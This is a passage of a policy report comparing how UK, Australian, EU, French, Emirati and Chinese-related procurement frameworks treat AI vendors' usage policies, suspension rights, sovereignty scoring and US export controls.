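G-Cloud 15 limits a supplier's power to suspend service, whatever the supplier's own policy provides. A supplier can rely on suspension or termination terms in its policy only if the customer's use is a criminal offence or a genuine risk to the supplier's systems. Under a separate provision on material breaches of the policy, the supplier must notify the customer in writing and, unless security requires faster action, allow at least five days to fix the problem before suspending access. It can suspend access immediately if the law requires it, if other customers face imminent harm or if an intruder is using the service. Any suspension must be as narrow and as short as is reasonably practicable.

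These provisions leave some doubt about a use that is lawful but forbidden by the vendor. Because the use is neither a crime nor a security risk, the policy's own suspension terms would not apply. The notice procedure has no such limit, so the supplier could probably use it. A ministry might answer that the narrower suspension terms govern every dispute over how it uses a service. I think the supplier has the better argument, but only on the text, because the framework lists the notice procedure as a separate ground.

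On paper, this puts the UK between Microsoft's terms in Israel, which allowed the company to cut off services, and the leaked Nimbus terms, which forbid cutoffs. A British customer gets a warning and a few days to comply, or to copy its data and leave. The supplier can act only if it learns of the breach, and in AWS's filing, buyers acknowledge that AWS cannot monitor their accounts.

### When the policy belongs to another company

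Under G-Cloud 15, if a supplier's terms incorporate another company's policy, by hyperlink or otherwise, that policy is unenforceable against the buyer. This includes a developer's usage policy that a reseller links to in its terms.

Suppose a British agency orders Claude from a reseller whose acceptable use policy has a line requiring customers to follow Anthropic's policy. On a plain reading of the framework, that line does not bind the agency to Anthropic's restrictions. The reseller may still have promised Anthropic that its customers would comply. It could protect itself by copying the restrictions into its own policy, which can then be named in the order form. Otherwise it is in much the same position as resellers under the GSA's March draft, caught between a government customer and a developer that can cut off its supply.

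This rule may matter more for AI than the ranking does, because a policy that isn't in the contract doesn't bind the buyer. The developer's filters would still work, however.

### The Ministry of Defence

The optional Ministry of Defence terms rank fifth in G-Cloud 15's order of precedence, one place below the supplier's usage policy. If the ministry ordered a model on these terms and named the supplier's policy, the policy would override the terms wherever the two conflicted. The Pentagon demanded nearly the opposite from Anthropic.

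The ministry also has its own standard conditions for defence contracts, known as DEFCONs. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that these conditions were built around patents, designs and technical documents and do not cover training data or model weights. The ministry's AI directive, JSP 936, calls for an assessment of foreign export controls so that the ministry keeps the "necessary Freedom of Action" to maintain, modify, upgrade and operate its AI. According to CSIS, the directive's right of access to a model's weights and data gives no protection if the supplier refuses to cooperate.

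CSIS recommends holding copies of models with a neutral third party, naming successor suppliers in advance and setting minimum notice periods before a vendor can withdraw or materially change a service. These measures would help the ministry if a vendor left or cut it off, but they would not allow it to use a model in ways the vendor forbids. CSIS's account describes nothing like Hegseth's requirement that every contract include "any lawful use" language.

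Outsiders can't tell what the ministry has agreed for its most sensitive work. G-Cloud 15 has a separate section for hosting information classified above OFFICIAL, the lowest British security classification. Suppliers in that section may not publicise their contracts, the government does not intend to publish them, and the suppliers' standard terms are confidential. The procurement data company Stotles lists 16 successful suppliers, all with names withheld.

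*Anthropic, OpenAI, and the new rules of Defence AI* (Page and Lunden, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, the ministry had not publicly announced any use of Claude or GPT models on classified networks on the American scale. It also found no public rupture between a European defence ministry and a leading AI developer. The lack of public announcements or disputes could mean that the ministry had accepted the vendors' terms, negotiated exceptions in private or not yet asked for anything the vendors forbid.

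Drawing on Anthropic's dispute, the law firm CMS told British public bodies in April to check whether their AI agreements deal adequately with usage restrictions and the loss of a major provider (*Government Meets AI*, 2026). A buyer's room to negotiate depends partly on its alternatives. The ministry reportedly awarded the American company Palantir a £240 million contract without competition in December 2025 because no other supplier offered comparable services and the work had to fit existing systems (Piper, *Tech and the special relationship*, 2026).

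### Measures favouring British suppliers

The UK government has begun trying to widen its choice of AI suppliers. CSIS describes a cross-government directive of March 2026 that classifies AI as critical to national security and directs departments to prioritise UK suppliers. DSIT's £500 million Sovereign AI Unit offers British AI companies investment, computing power and research funding to reduce reliance on foreign providers for security-critical AI.

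Defence purchasing has also become more open to smaller companies. Since April 2026, software and AI have been eligible for a three-month fast track, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. A £900 million framework for AI that supports military decisions has 26 suppliers, and half of those named are small or medium-sized British companies.

Replacing an American vendor with a British one removes the American usage policy only if the British company has its own model. If it has built its product on Claude or GPT, the developer's restrictions still bind the British company, and the developer's filters may block requests. CSIS wants suppliers above a certain threshold to disclose which foundation models they use and which countries their systems run in. Without that information, a department following the March directive might not know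 whose usage policy applies to the product it bought.

Piper doubts that any European company can yet match the largest American ones. He worries more about Washington than about the vendors, noting that the US suspended a technology agreement with the UK in December 2025 amid disputes over a digital sales tax and farm trade. Using British suppliers would also reduce exposure to such pressure, but only if their technology did not rely on American models.

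### Australia's memorandum and model clauses

The Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April, less than a month after the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk. The memorandum covers safety research, economic data, infrastructure and possible uses of AI in the public service. Like the British memoranda, it has no legal effect, gives the company no preference in procurement and does not address permitted uses. Anthropic states that it is "committed to upholding Australia's laws and values", but it could obey those laws and still refuse to support some of the uses they allow.

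Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets guidance for government technology purchases, has published more detailed rules. Agencies can insert its AI model clauses into their contracts or use its complete contract template for AI supplied as a cloud service.

The model clauses mainly restrict the seller. A seller must tell the agency and get its written approval before using AI to provide a service, according to the law firm DDG. The clauses ban systems made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and using one is grounds for immediate termination. Sellers must also make human oversight possible and keep the system's workings traceable. Version 2.0 extended the clauses to a wider range of purchases, according to JD Supra's *Australia’s Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*.

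A usage policy, by contrast, restricts the buyer. The law firm JWS (2025) criticised the clauses for not recognising the buyer's role in using AI safely, for example when the agency supplies the data. An agency could therefore sign both the model clauses and a vendor's usage policy without any obvious conflict. *Legal update no. 327* from AGS, the government's own legal service, explains that the clauses do not form a whole contract and that buyers must select and adapt them. No legislation requires them, and agencies have to negotiate them with vendors, as the law firm Maddocks points out. Whether the usage policy still applies depends on the rest of the contract.

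Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, additional terms apply only if the buyer agrees to them in writing and the parties list them in Item 10 of the contract details. Any other terms the seller tries to add "will have no effect", including terms that a user accepts by clicking "I agree". An optional clause confirms that this covers the seller's licence agreements and notices. A vendor's usage policy therefore does not apply unless the agency agrees to include it.

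If the agency lists the policy, its rank is uncertain. The template puts the contract terms first, then the contract details, then the schedules, and finally any documents included by reference. A policy that appears in Item 10 only as a link might rank last. But the ranking is "subject to" the clause on additional terms, so a vendor could argue that terms the buyer has expressly accepted should prevail.

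The template is guidance and does not show what any agency has signed. A large vendor can refuse to sell unless Item 10 includes its policy. The template is good evidence of the DTA's preferred starting point, but it does not show that Australia has overridden any company's policy.

### One forbidden use under both contracts

Suppose a home affairs ministry buys an image-analysis model directly from its American developer to compare faces in railway station footage with photographs of missing children. National law allows this, but the developer's usage policy bans all facial recognition.

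| What the parties signed | UK: G-Cloud 15 | Australia: DTA template |
|---|---|---|
| The contract does not list the usage policy | The ministry may compare faces | The ministry may compare faces |
| The contract lists the policy and does not mention face matching | The policy forbids it | The policy forbids it |
| The contract lists the policy and also describes face matching as part of the purchase | Probably allowed if the description is in the order form | Unclear, because the policy's rank is uncertain |

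In both countries, the first thing to check is whether the buyer listed the vendor's usage policy. The main difference is that the British form has a space for the policy, while under the Australian template it is an addition that the buyer must approve.

In the UK, the outcome also depends on where the ministry describes the work. The order form ranks first, so a line there about matching faces of missing children should prevail over the developer's ban. The form lets buyers move complicated descriptions into a separate specification, but that document ranks fifth, so the usage policy would prevail over the same line there.

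If the British ministry thinks of face matching only after signing, it has fewer options. It could ask the developer for a written exception. It might cite Crown Commercial Service's *CCS General Terms* (2025), under which a supplier's own policies must not conflict with the contract, but those terms rank sixth and a listed usage policy is itself part of the contract. A special term permitting every lawful use would have needed the developer's agreement, and might still fail because special terms may not materially amend the contract. The ministry can also end the order on 30 days' notice and buy from another supplier, although it may owe money if it had committed to a minimum purchase. If it goes ahead with face matching without the developer's agreement, it is in breach and the developer can start the notice procedure.

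An Australian ministry that never listed the developer's usage policy does not commit a breach by using the model to compare faces, but the developer's filter may still block the request. The template requires products to be fit for the purpose in Item 15 of the contract details and for "other known purposes". If the ministry wrote face matching into Item 15 before signing, a model that blocks it is arguably defective, and the ministry can demand a remedy. A developer that notices this use in Item 15 can insist on its usage policy or decline the sale.

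## European Union and France: choosing suppliers to control the terms

EU institutions and France have mostly tried to protect themselves from vendors' decisions by choosing vendors carefully. The European Commission scores cloud suppliers on their independence from foreign control and has proposed a law that would extend similar checks to the whole public sector. France's armed forces have an agreement with Mistral, a French AI developer. These measures can help a buyer whose supplier might receive orders from a foreign government. They protect buyers much less from usage policies, because a European vendor can forbid uses just as an American one can.

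### Model clauses that leave the usage policy alone

Since September 2023, the EU has had model contract clauses for public bodies buying AI. It updated them in March 2025 to match the AI Act, its main law on the technology. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* lists a full version for systems the Act classes as high-risk, a light version for other systems, and a commentary. Using the clauses is optional. The full version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), is a working document and not an official position.

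Nearly all the duties in the full version fall on the supplier, which must manage risks, check its training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and submit to audits. The clauses come closest to addressing permitted uses where they define "Intended Purpose" as the use the public body intends for the system. Under the AI Act, the system's provider decides its intended purpose, so the clauses move that decision to the buyer.

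The buyer's control is incomplete, however, because the definition also includes the supplier's instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. Suppose a city buys an image-search tool for its archives, and the instructions say the tool is not for identifying people. If the city later wants to use it to find a missing person in old photographs, the supplier can argue that the contract's definition excludes this.

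A buyer who uses the system outside its intended purpose is not automatically in breach. The clauses require the supplier to assess the risk of foreseeable misuse and test for it. They do not give the supplier a right to cut off a buyer for use outside the intended purpose, but they do not remove that right if it appears elsewhere in the contract. They bar the supplier from suspending its obligations in only one situation, a dispute over its fee for helping with an audit.

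The EU model clauses form a schedule to a larger agreement and do not specify whether they take precedence over the supplier's own terms. A usage policy attached to the same agreement would therefore usually apply in full. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update "really minor" and complains that the commentary does little to explain how the clauses fit with the rest of a contract. That relationship determines how far a usage policy applies, and the British and Australian templates set it out more fully.

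One provision would help a buyer identify restrictions early by requiring the supplier's technical documentation to describe any pre-trained systems from other companies, along with the licences and contracts that govern them. A city buying a chatbot built on Claude should learn from this documentation that Anthropic's terms apply. But knowing about a restriction does not release the city or its supplier from it.

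### The prosecutor's email account

The best-known European case of a public official losing an American service involved US sanctions, not a usage policy. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the Hague-based International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. US companies generally may not provide services to a person under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

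Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court, and that it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both versions can be true, since an institution can keep its service while one person loses an account. Microsoft's statement left open whether the company or the Court's own administrators had disabled the account. That matters for judging Microsoft but matters less to a buyer worried about dependence, because in either case a decision made in Washington led to an official at a court in The Hague losing access.

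In October 2025 the Court confirmed to the German newspaper Handelsblatt that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Zendis, a company owned by the German government. US sanctions do not bind a German company as they bind Microsoft, but they may still deter one, because Trump's order also allows penalties against foreigners who give a sanctioned person material or technological support.

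A few months later, Microsoft chose to cut off services to the Israeli military unit after finding that it had breached the company's terms, which nobody had accused Khan of doing. No government is known to have ordered Microsoft to act against the unit.

A buyer can negotiate safeguards against a cut-off like Israel's, such as notice and time to fix a breach, as in the UK's G-Cloud contract, or a ban on suspension, which Israel reportedly obtained from Google and Amazon. Such clauses cannot override US sanctions. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The promise is useful, but Microsoft would have to obey the order if it lost.

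Protection against a foreign government therefore depends on who owns the vendor, where its staff and equipment are, and whether the service could run without the vendor.

### How the Commission scores a cloud supplier

In October 2025 the European Commission began measuring suppliers' digital sovereignty in a tender for its own cloud services. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives and assesses each supplier in two ways.

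The first assessment gives the supplier a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) from 0 to 4 for each of the eight objectives. At SEAL-0, a service is under exclusive non-EU control. At SEAL-2, EU law applies and can be enforced, but the service still depends on foreign companies in important ways. At SEAL-3, foreign companies have only marginal control, and at SEAL-4 they have none. The buyer sets a minimum level and rejects any supplier that falls below it on even one objective. The supplier's overall level is the lowest of its eight levels.

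Suppliers that pass then receive a sovereignty score, which counts towards the quality mark of their bids. For each objective, the buyer divides the supplier's points by the maximum available and multiplies the result by a fixed weight. The score is the sum of the eight results. Here is the calculation for an invented supplier, a European company that runs its own data centres but relies on imported hardware and some American software:

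| Objective | Weight | Share of points won | Contribution to score | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic (ownership, financing, continuity) | 15% | 80% | 12 | 3 |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | 90% | 9 | 3 |
| Data and AI | 10% | 70% | 7 | 3 |
| Operational | 15% | 80% | 12 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 50% | 10 | 2 |
| Technology | 15% | 60% | 9 | 3 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 90% | 9 | 3 |
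| Environmental sustainability | 5% | 80% | 4 | 3 |
| **Overall** | **100%** | | **72** | **2** |

The supplier scores 72 out of 100, but its overall level is only SEAL-2 because of its supply chain. If the buyer required SEAL-3, it would have to reject this bid, even if the only rival scored 60 and reached SEAL-3 in every category.

Exposure to foreign law has little effect on the weighted score. If the supplier became heavily exposed and its legal points fell from 90% to 10%, its score would drop by only eight points, to 64. The Commission explains that its tender already had strong legal safeguards, and a supplier that exposed would probably fail the minimum level anyway. EuroStack (2025), an initiative for a European technology industry, argues that control under EU jurisdiction should be a strict precondition. The minimum level is already a kind of precondition, but EuroStack would set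 it higher to rule out the indirect control from outside the EU that SEAL-2 allows.

Few real scores are available. European Cloud (2026) reports that the cloud provider Safespring gave itself 86.25% and named widespread non-EU hardware as a constraint. A self-assessment is weak evidence of how an official evaluator would score the same company. In its later *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, the European Commission admits that checking bidders' own declarations took significant effort and that SEAL-4 is "not today relevant" because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware.

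The guidance is most specific about what happens when a foreign company withdraws its technology. At SEAL-2, the service keeps running but receives no more updates or security patches. At SEAL-3, its continuity is fully guaranteed, and EU member states are not exposed to foreign export controls. SEAL-4 would extend that protection to international institutions. The guidance gives no examples of these, but the ICC is the obvious one after Khan's experience.

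The framework barely addresses usage policies. Under the 2025 text, a supplier gets credit for being able to keep operating despite "requests to cease or suspend the service". Such a request could come from a software company enforcing its own policy against the supplier's customers, but the guidance describes the item only as withdrawn or disrupted vendor support. Another objective covers how much autonomy customers keep over AI capabilities, but its list of things to assess doesn't include permitted uses. A wholly European supplier that banned facial recognition could apparently score as well as one that allowed it.

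### The winners of the tender

The Commission required at least SEAL-2 and awarded four contracts on 17 April 2026. Together they are worth up to €180 million over six years, as Marchandon (2026) reported for Reuters. The results appear in the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026):

| Winner | Partners | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Post Telecom (Luxembourg) | OVHcloud, CleverCloud | SEAL-3 |
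| STACKIT (Germany) | None named | SEAL-3 |
| Scaleway (France) | None named | SEAL-3 |
| Proximus (Belgium) | S3NS, Clarence, Mistral | SEAL-2 |

The Proximus award is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of sovereignty. The consortium includes S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud, and its technical environment is based on Google's technology, though only EU companies operate it. The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) interpreted the award as a signal that non-European technology can count as sovereign if it is governed strictly enough.

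The Commission stated that a non-EU third party cannot block the winning providers, but its own guidance suggests a weaker assurance for Proximus. If Google's technology were withdrawn, a SEAL-2 service would keep working but become steadily less safe without security patches. This gives the customer time to move, which Khan did not have. That may be enough for ordinary office systems, but it is poorly suited to anything a government must keep running through a long dispute with Washington.

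### A proposed law for the whole public sector

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed to turn this kind of assessment into law. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. It lists embargoes, sanctions and "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" as risks of this dependence that could disrupt a service. The quoted phrase is broad enough to include a company enforcing its own policy, though the remedies mostly concern foreign states.

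The Act would create four "Union assurance levels", separate from the SEAL levels. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), from the law firm Covington & Burling, details the requirements.

| Level | Main requirements | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure, assets and customer data in the EU | Yes, if it guarantees that it need not report unexploited vulnerabilities to foreign authorities |
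| 2 | Operating staff in the EU too, plus protection against interruption, foreign access to data and foreign sanctions | Yes, but it might have to separate its European business from the parent |
| 3 | Ownership and control in the EU | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as a safe country for this purpose |
| 4 | EU control of the provider and of the design and maintenance of its software | No |

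The United States would find it hard to obtain recognition at level 3, which requires that the foreign country be unable to compel cloud providers to degrade or disrupt their services. US sanctions can require American companies to do so.

Public bodies would generally have to use services that meet at least level 1. Each member state would identify which of its public activities help preserve public order, in fields such as health, energy, policing and defence, and assign them level 2, 3 or 4. An agency using a non-compliant service would have at most 12 months to switch. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* forecasts that about a fifth of public-sector workloads will fall under level 2, the lowest level that requires services to be insulated from foreign sanctions.

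The ICC would gain little directly because it is not an EU body. The Commission has only left open the possibility of international organisations based in the EU later joining a planned network for sharing cloud capacity among public authorities.

The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November, still lists the Act as a proposal, so its terms do not bind buyers yet. A week earlier, members of the Parliament said the Act should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European industry compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

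If the Act passes, it will have little effect on usage policies. The assurance levels apply to cloud services, and a European cloud company can offer an American model. The developer's restrictions would still apply whatever the cloud company's assurance level, as they do to British products built on Claude or GPT.

### Cost and capability

One objection to these measures is that the EU has too few data centres. The Commission itself says so, and wants to triple capacity within five to seven years. Until that happens, buyers who must leave the largest companies will compete for space at smaller ones. Inside Global Tech warns that public bodies may also delay moving to the cloud until they know which level they need. It adds that 27 governments may assign different levels to the same activity.

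Industry groups also object on trade grounds. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gives the position of CCIA, an association of technology companies whose members include American cloud providers that would lose business. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the stakeholders who call the proposal discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU. Their warning about fragmentation could still be right, especially as Covington's lawyers see a similar risk in the national assessments.

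How much quality a buyer gives up by choosing a European supplier depends on the product. The Commission praised the technical level of all four winners of its tender, which was mainly for cloud platforms and the tools developers use on them, and said European providers were "closing the gap". The choice is much narrower for advanced AI models. Page and Lunden describe Mistral as virtually the only credible European developer of general-purpose models at that level. A buyer that insists on a European model therefore has almost no alternative if Mistral's terms or performance disappoint, and little bargaining power over either.

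The Act would let a public body buy an unrecognised cloud service if no adequate alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. A separate rule would require buyers to reward a bidder's contribution to European industry in tenders involving innovative cloud and AI products. The Commission suggests a weight of no more than 15 points out of 120 for this contribution, so an American supplier with a clearly better product could still win.

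Some supporters of sovereignty think the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is too weak. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) concludes that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build an open European alternative. It criticises the Commission for treating dependence as an information security risk and for tying the stricter levels to the preservation of public order.

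I think the cost objection is strongest for everyday services, where a cut-off is unlikely and a few weeks of disruption would be bearable. It is weaker for courts, police and armed forces, where a government might reasonably accept a somewhat worse tool to be sure it will still work during a dispute with the supplier's home country. The proposal's graded levels roughly follow this logic, but whether they do so in practice will depend on national risk assessments, which nobody has yet carried out.

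### France's agreement with Mistral

France comes closest in Europe to testing replacement, in which a government turns to a supplier whose terms suit it better. In January 2026 Mistral announced an agreement with the Ministry of the Armed Forces. According to Page and Lunden, the agreement gives the armed forces and the ministry's research institutions and public agencies access to Mistral's models, other products and experts. AMIAD, the ministry's agency for AI, oversees the work.

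Almost nothing else about the agreement was public by March. Page and Lunden could not establish whether it covers the selection and attack of targets, or whether Mistral would accept domestic surveillance or lethal uses, the two subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Mistral's general usage policy would not settle the matter even if it addressed both, because a vendor can make exceptions for a government, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. France may have accepted Mistral's terms, negotiated changes or imposed its own.

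It is unclear whether France replaced another supplier, and there is no public sign that the ministry had used an American model and run into its restrictions. The choice seems to reflect a general wish for what French officials call strategic autonomy. It therefore shows how a government can avoid a foreign vendor's terms in advance, but not how it would fare after a dispute.

Because Mistral is French, Washington cannot order it to stop serving the French army in the way it can order an American company, although Washington may still have some leverage through American hardware and software. Mistral also publishes some of its models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to run and modify them and does not list forbidden uses. If the ministry ran one of those models on its own servers, Mistral could not switch it off or use the licence to object to how the army used it. The ministry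 would still want newer models and help from Mistral's engineers, and Mistral could attach conditions to both.

A government can still clash with a domestic supplier over permitted uses. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was with an American company, and Mistral's managers or employees could likewise object to a French operation.

The French state has much more power in a dispute with a domestic vendor such as Mistral, which is subject to French courts and legislation. The government can requisition goods and services for national defence, much as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. It could do little against an American vendor except complain or end the contract.

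Disputes over usage policies therefore fall under national law, where the government usually has the advantage. That will satisfy a minister who regards these policies as foreign interference. But people who value them as a check on surveillance or autonomous weapons have reason to worry that a vendor with one dominant customer at home will find it harder to refuse that customer's demands, and that outsiders will not learn what the vendor agreed to.

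### The military gap in the AI Act

EU law already sets some of the limits on civilian policing that vendors write into their policies. The AI Act prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, and it tightly restricts police use of real-time facial recognition in public places. OpenAI's usage policy has very similar rules, but a European police force would face the legal limits even without them.

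The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Ball (2026), in *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reverberates in European Capitals*, writes that this exclusion is "already starting to look like an anachronism". The same general-purpose model can summarise hospital records and rank bombing targets. Ingvild Bode, who directs the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, told Ball that it makes little sense to discuss civilian and military rules separately when the same companies supply both sectors.

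An any-lawful-use clause would therefore give a European army more freedom than a European police force. The army remains bound by national law and the law of armed conflict, but neither contains detailed rules on language models, so a vendor's usage policy may be the most specific written limit on their use. The risk assessments in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would cover defence, so the EU would have a say in who may supply an army's cloud, though still not in how the army uses the AI running on it.

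Tsvetelina van Benthem, an Oxford lecturer in international law, questions how much a promise of lawful use is worth, because states have not agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon or as meaningful human involvement in an attack. She also sees no court where the United States could realistically be held to account, but companies could be sued in many countries for supplying a system that cannot comply with the law. This legal risk gives vendors a practical reason to keep limits on military use, and it would apply to a French company as much as to an American one.

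### Two European lessons from the Anthropic dispute

European analysts agreed that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was a warning, but drew different conclusions from it. Jitse Goutbeek, of the European Policy Centre in Brussels, was alarmed at the loss of Anthropic's limits. In *The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for opposing killer robots. Europe must respond* (2026), he urges governments to favour developers "that verifiably respect international law" when they buy AI. He also wants them to spend defence money on testing the reliability of military AI, especially in the American equipment they depend on. Finally, he wants them to press the Pentagon and OpenAI to explain how they ensure human oversight.

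Marc De Vos, co-head of the Brussels think tank Itinera, was more concerned about dependence. He told Ball that governments outside the United States must control their own technology or depend on both the US government and US companies. He thought Trump would be happy to let American companies limit what other countries do in war, as long as they could not limit the United States.

These two pieces of advice can conflict, because Goutbeek's would lead a European ministry towards a company like Anthropic, whose restrictions it would welcome, while De Vos's would lead it away from any foreign company able to restrict it, however good the restrictions. A ministry could partly reconcile them by writing the limits into its own contracts and requiring every supplier, European or not, to meet them. The limits would then still apply if the ministry changed supplier. But a government that sets its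 own limits can also drop them, as the Pentagon can with the policies cited in OpenAI's contract. Goutbeek therefore wants multilateral commitments, with verification, that bind allies as well as adversaries.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, is less sure that Europe will take either course. She thinks the dispute may push governments towards common rules, or may start a race to the bottom in which they buy mostly American models for defence because nobody wants to fall behind. Her suspicion that the dispute began as a misunderstanding over a contractual formality is hard to believe, given the months of negotiation in the court record. Her worry about a race is more persuasive, because European governments have only one obvious domestic supplier of advanced models and have not agreed on any limits to demand from American suppliers.

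## United Arab Emirates and China: export controls carried in vendor terms

European governments worry that Washington could order an American vendor to stop serving them. In the United Arab Emirates and China, US export controls already limit what American companies may sell, and the companies pass those limits on in their contracts. A ministry in Abu Dhabi can therefore face conditions set by the US Commerce Department that it never negotiated. Anthropic has also refused Chinese-owned customers that no general export rule required it to refuse.

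### Microsoft, G42 and the assurance agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi company that develops AI and runs data centres. The companies announced the deal in *Microsoft and G42 partner to accelerate AI innovation in UAE and beyond*, along with a binding agreement that gave the US and UAE governments assurances about their joint work. They promised to obey US and international law on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is between Microsoft and G42, which drew it up in consultation with the two governments.

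A private contract of this kind makes the vendor a second enforcer of US law. American export controls already apply to American chips abroad, but US officials would find it hard to monitor a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft shares infrastructure with G42 and can withhold technology if G42 breaks the agreement. It is less clear how much the promise on responsible AI adds, because the United States has no general law on the subject.

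The announcement covers broad subjects but no specific duties. It does not list customers G42 must turn away, uses it must forbid or rules on who may access the systems, so any clause-by-clause account of the agreement would be a guess.

The chips needed separate licences. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that the Commerce Department had licensed it in September to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more Nvidia A100 chips to the UAE. Later that November, the department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a much more powerful Nvidia chip, if it met security and reporting requirements. Neither announcement listed the specific conditions.

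A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China shows more clearly what such conditions can contain. The rule moved applications to ship chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China or Macau from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, provided that the applicant met certain conditions (Federal Register, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, required the buyer to check its customers' identities rigorously and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant had to list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, as well as users elsewhere whose ultimate parent company was headquartered in one of them. An outside laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States.

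That rule does not govern sales to the UAE, but it shows how a licence condition becomes a contract term. A cloud company that has promised to keep certain parties off its chips needs to know who owns its customers and needs the right to cut off a customer that lied or let someone else in. It will presumably write both requirements into its terms of service, which apply to everyone who rents the chips, including a ministry.

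### What an Emirati public body can negotiate

Microsoft and G42 also sell a "sovereign cloud" to the Emirati public sector and to regulated industries. Hyde reports that G42 uses its knowledge of the UAE's sovereignty requirements to tailor the service to each customer. According to Gulf Insider's *Microsoft Expands Partnership With Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 on Cloud Offering*, the service gives customers Microsoft Azure's cloud and AI features and helps them comply with local privacy and regulatory requirements.

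Sovereignty in this sense mostly concerns the customer's data and Emirati law, and does not exempt the service from US export controls. Suppose the health ministry hires a Chinese-owned contractor to train a diagnostic model on computing power rented from this cloud. Emirati law allows this, and the ministry's contract permits every lawful use. The cloud operator might still have to deny the contractor access, because granting it could breach the licence under which the chips were exported.

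The methods that helped buyers in other countries would not solve the ministry's problem. An order-of-precedence clause like the GSA's has no effect on a restriction that US law imposes. The ministry could ask its own government to raise the matter in Washington. The UAE has some standing there because both governments took part in the 2024 consultations, and it has far more than a single ministry does.

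Microsoft can waive its ordinary usage policy because it wrote that policy, but it cannot waive export controls. It is not publicly known whether any Emirati agency has negotiated an exception to the usage policy.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies

American AI companies kept their products out of China before any export rule covered chatbots. RTÉ reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products are unavailable there, although some people reach American chatbots through virtual private networks. Anthropic's terms also excluded China, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

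Anthropic closed that route on 4 September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from places where Anthropic does not sell, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel a business to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that Chinese subsidiaries would use Claude to build military applications or train competing models on Claude's answers (distillation). Because of the legal risk, Anthropic decides by ownership, regardless of the proposed use. It would refuse a Chinese state railway's German subsidiary even if the subsidiary promised to use Claude only for timetables.

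US chip export rules had applied a similar ownership test for almost two years. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to any entity whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) dates the requirement to November 2023 and explains that it applies even when the entity itself is elsewhere. Anthropic applied much the same test to a product the chip rules did not cover.

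Anthropic's ban is stricter than the export controls in two ways. An exporter can apply for a licence to sell chips to a Chinese-owned company, even if the government will probably refuse, whereas Anthropic's announcement describes no way to apply for an exception. Anthropic's ban also covers minor uses, such as a single employee asking Claude to tidy up a spreadsheet.

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* relays a report that Chinese companies' indirect use of Claude breaks Anthropic's terms but neither American nor Chinese law. This second-hand account fits the history of US rules on models. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the government never enforced the framework and has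 since rescinded it. Sanctions and the rules on military users can still make a particular sale illegal.

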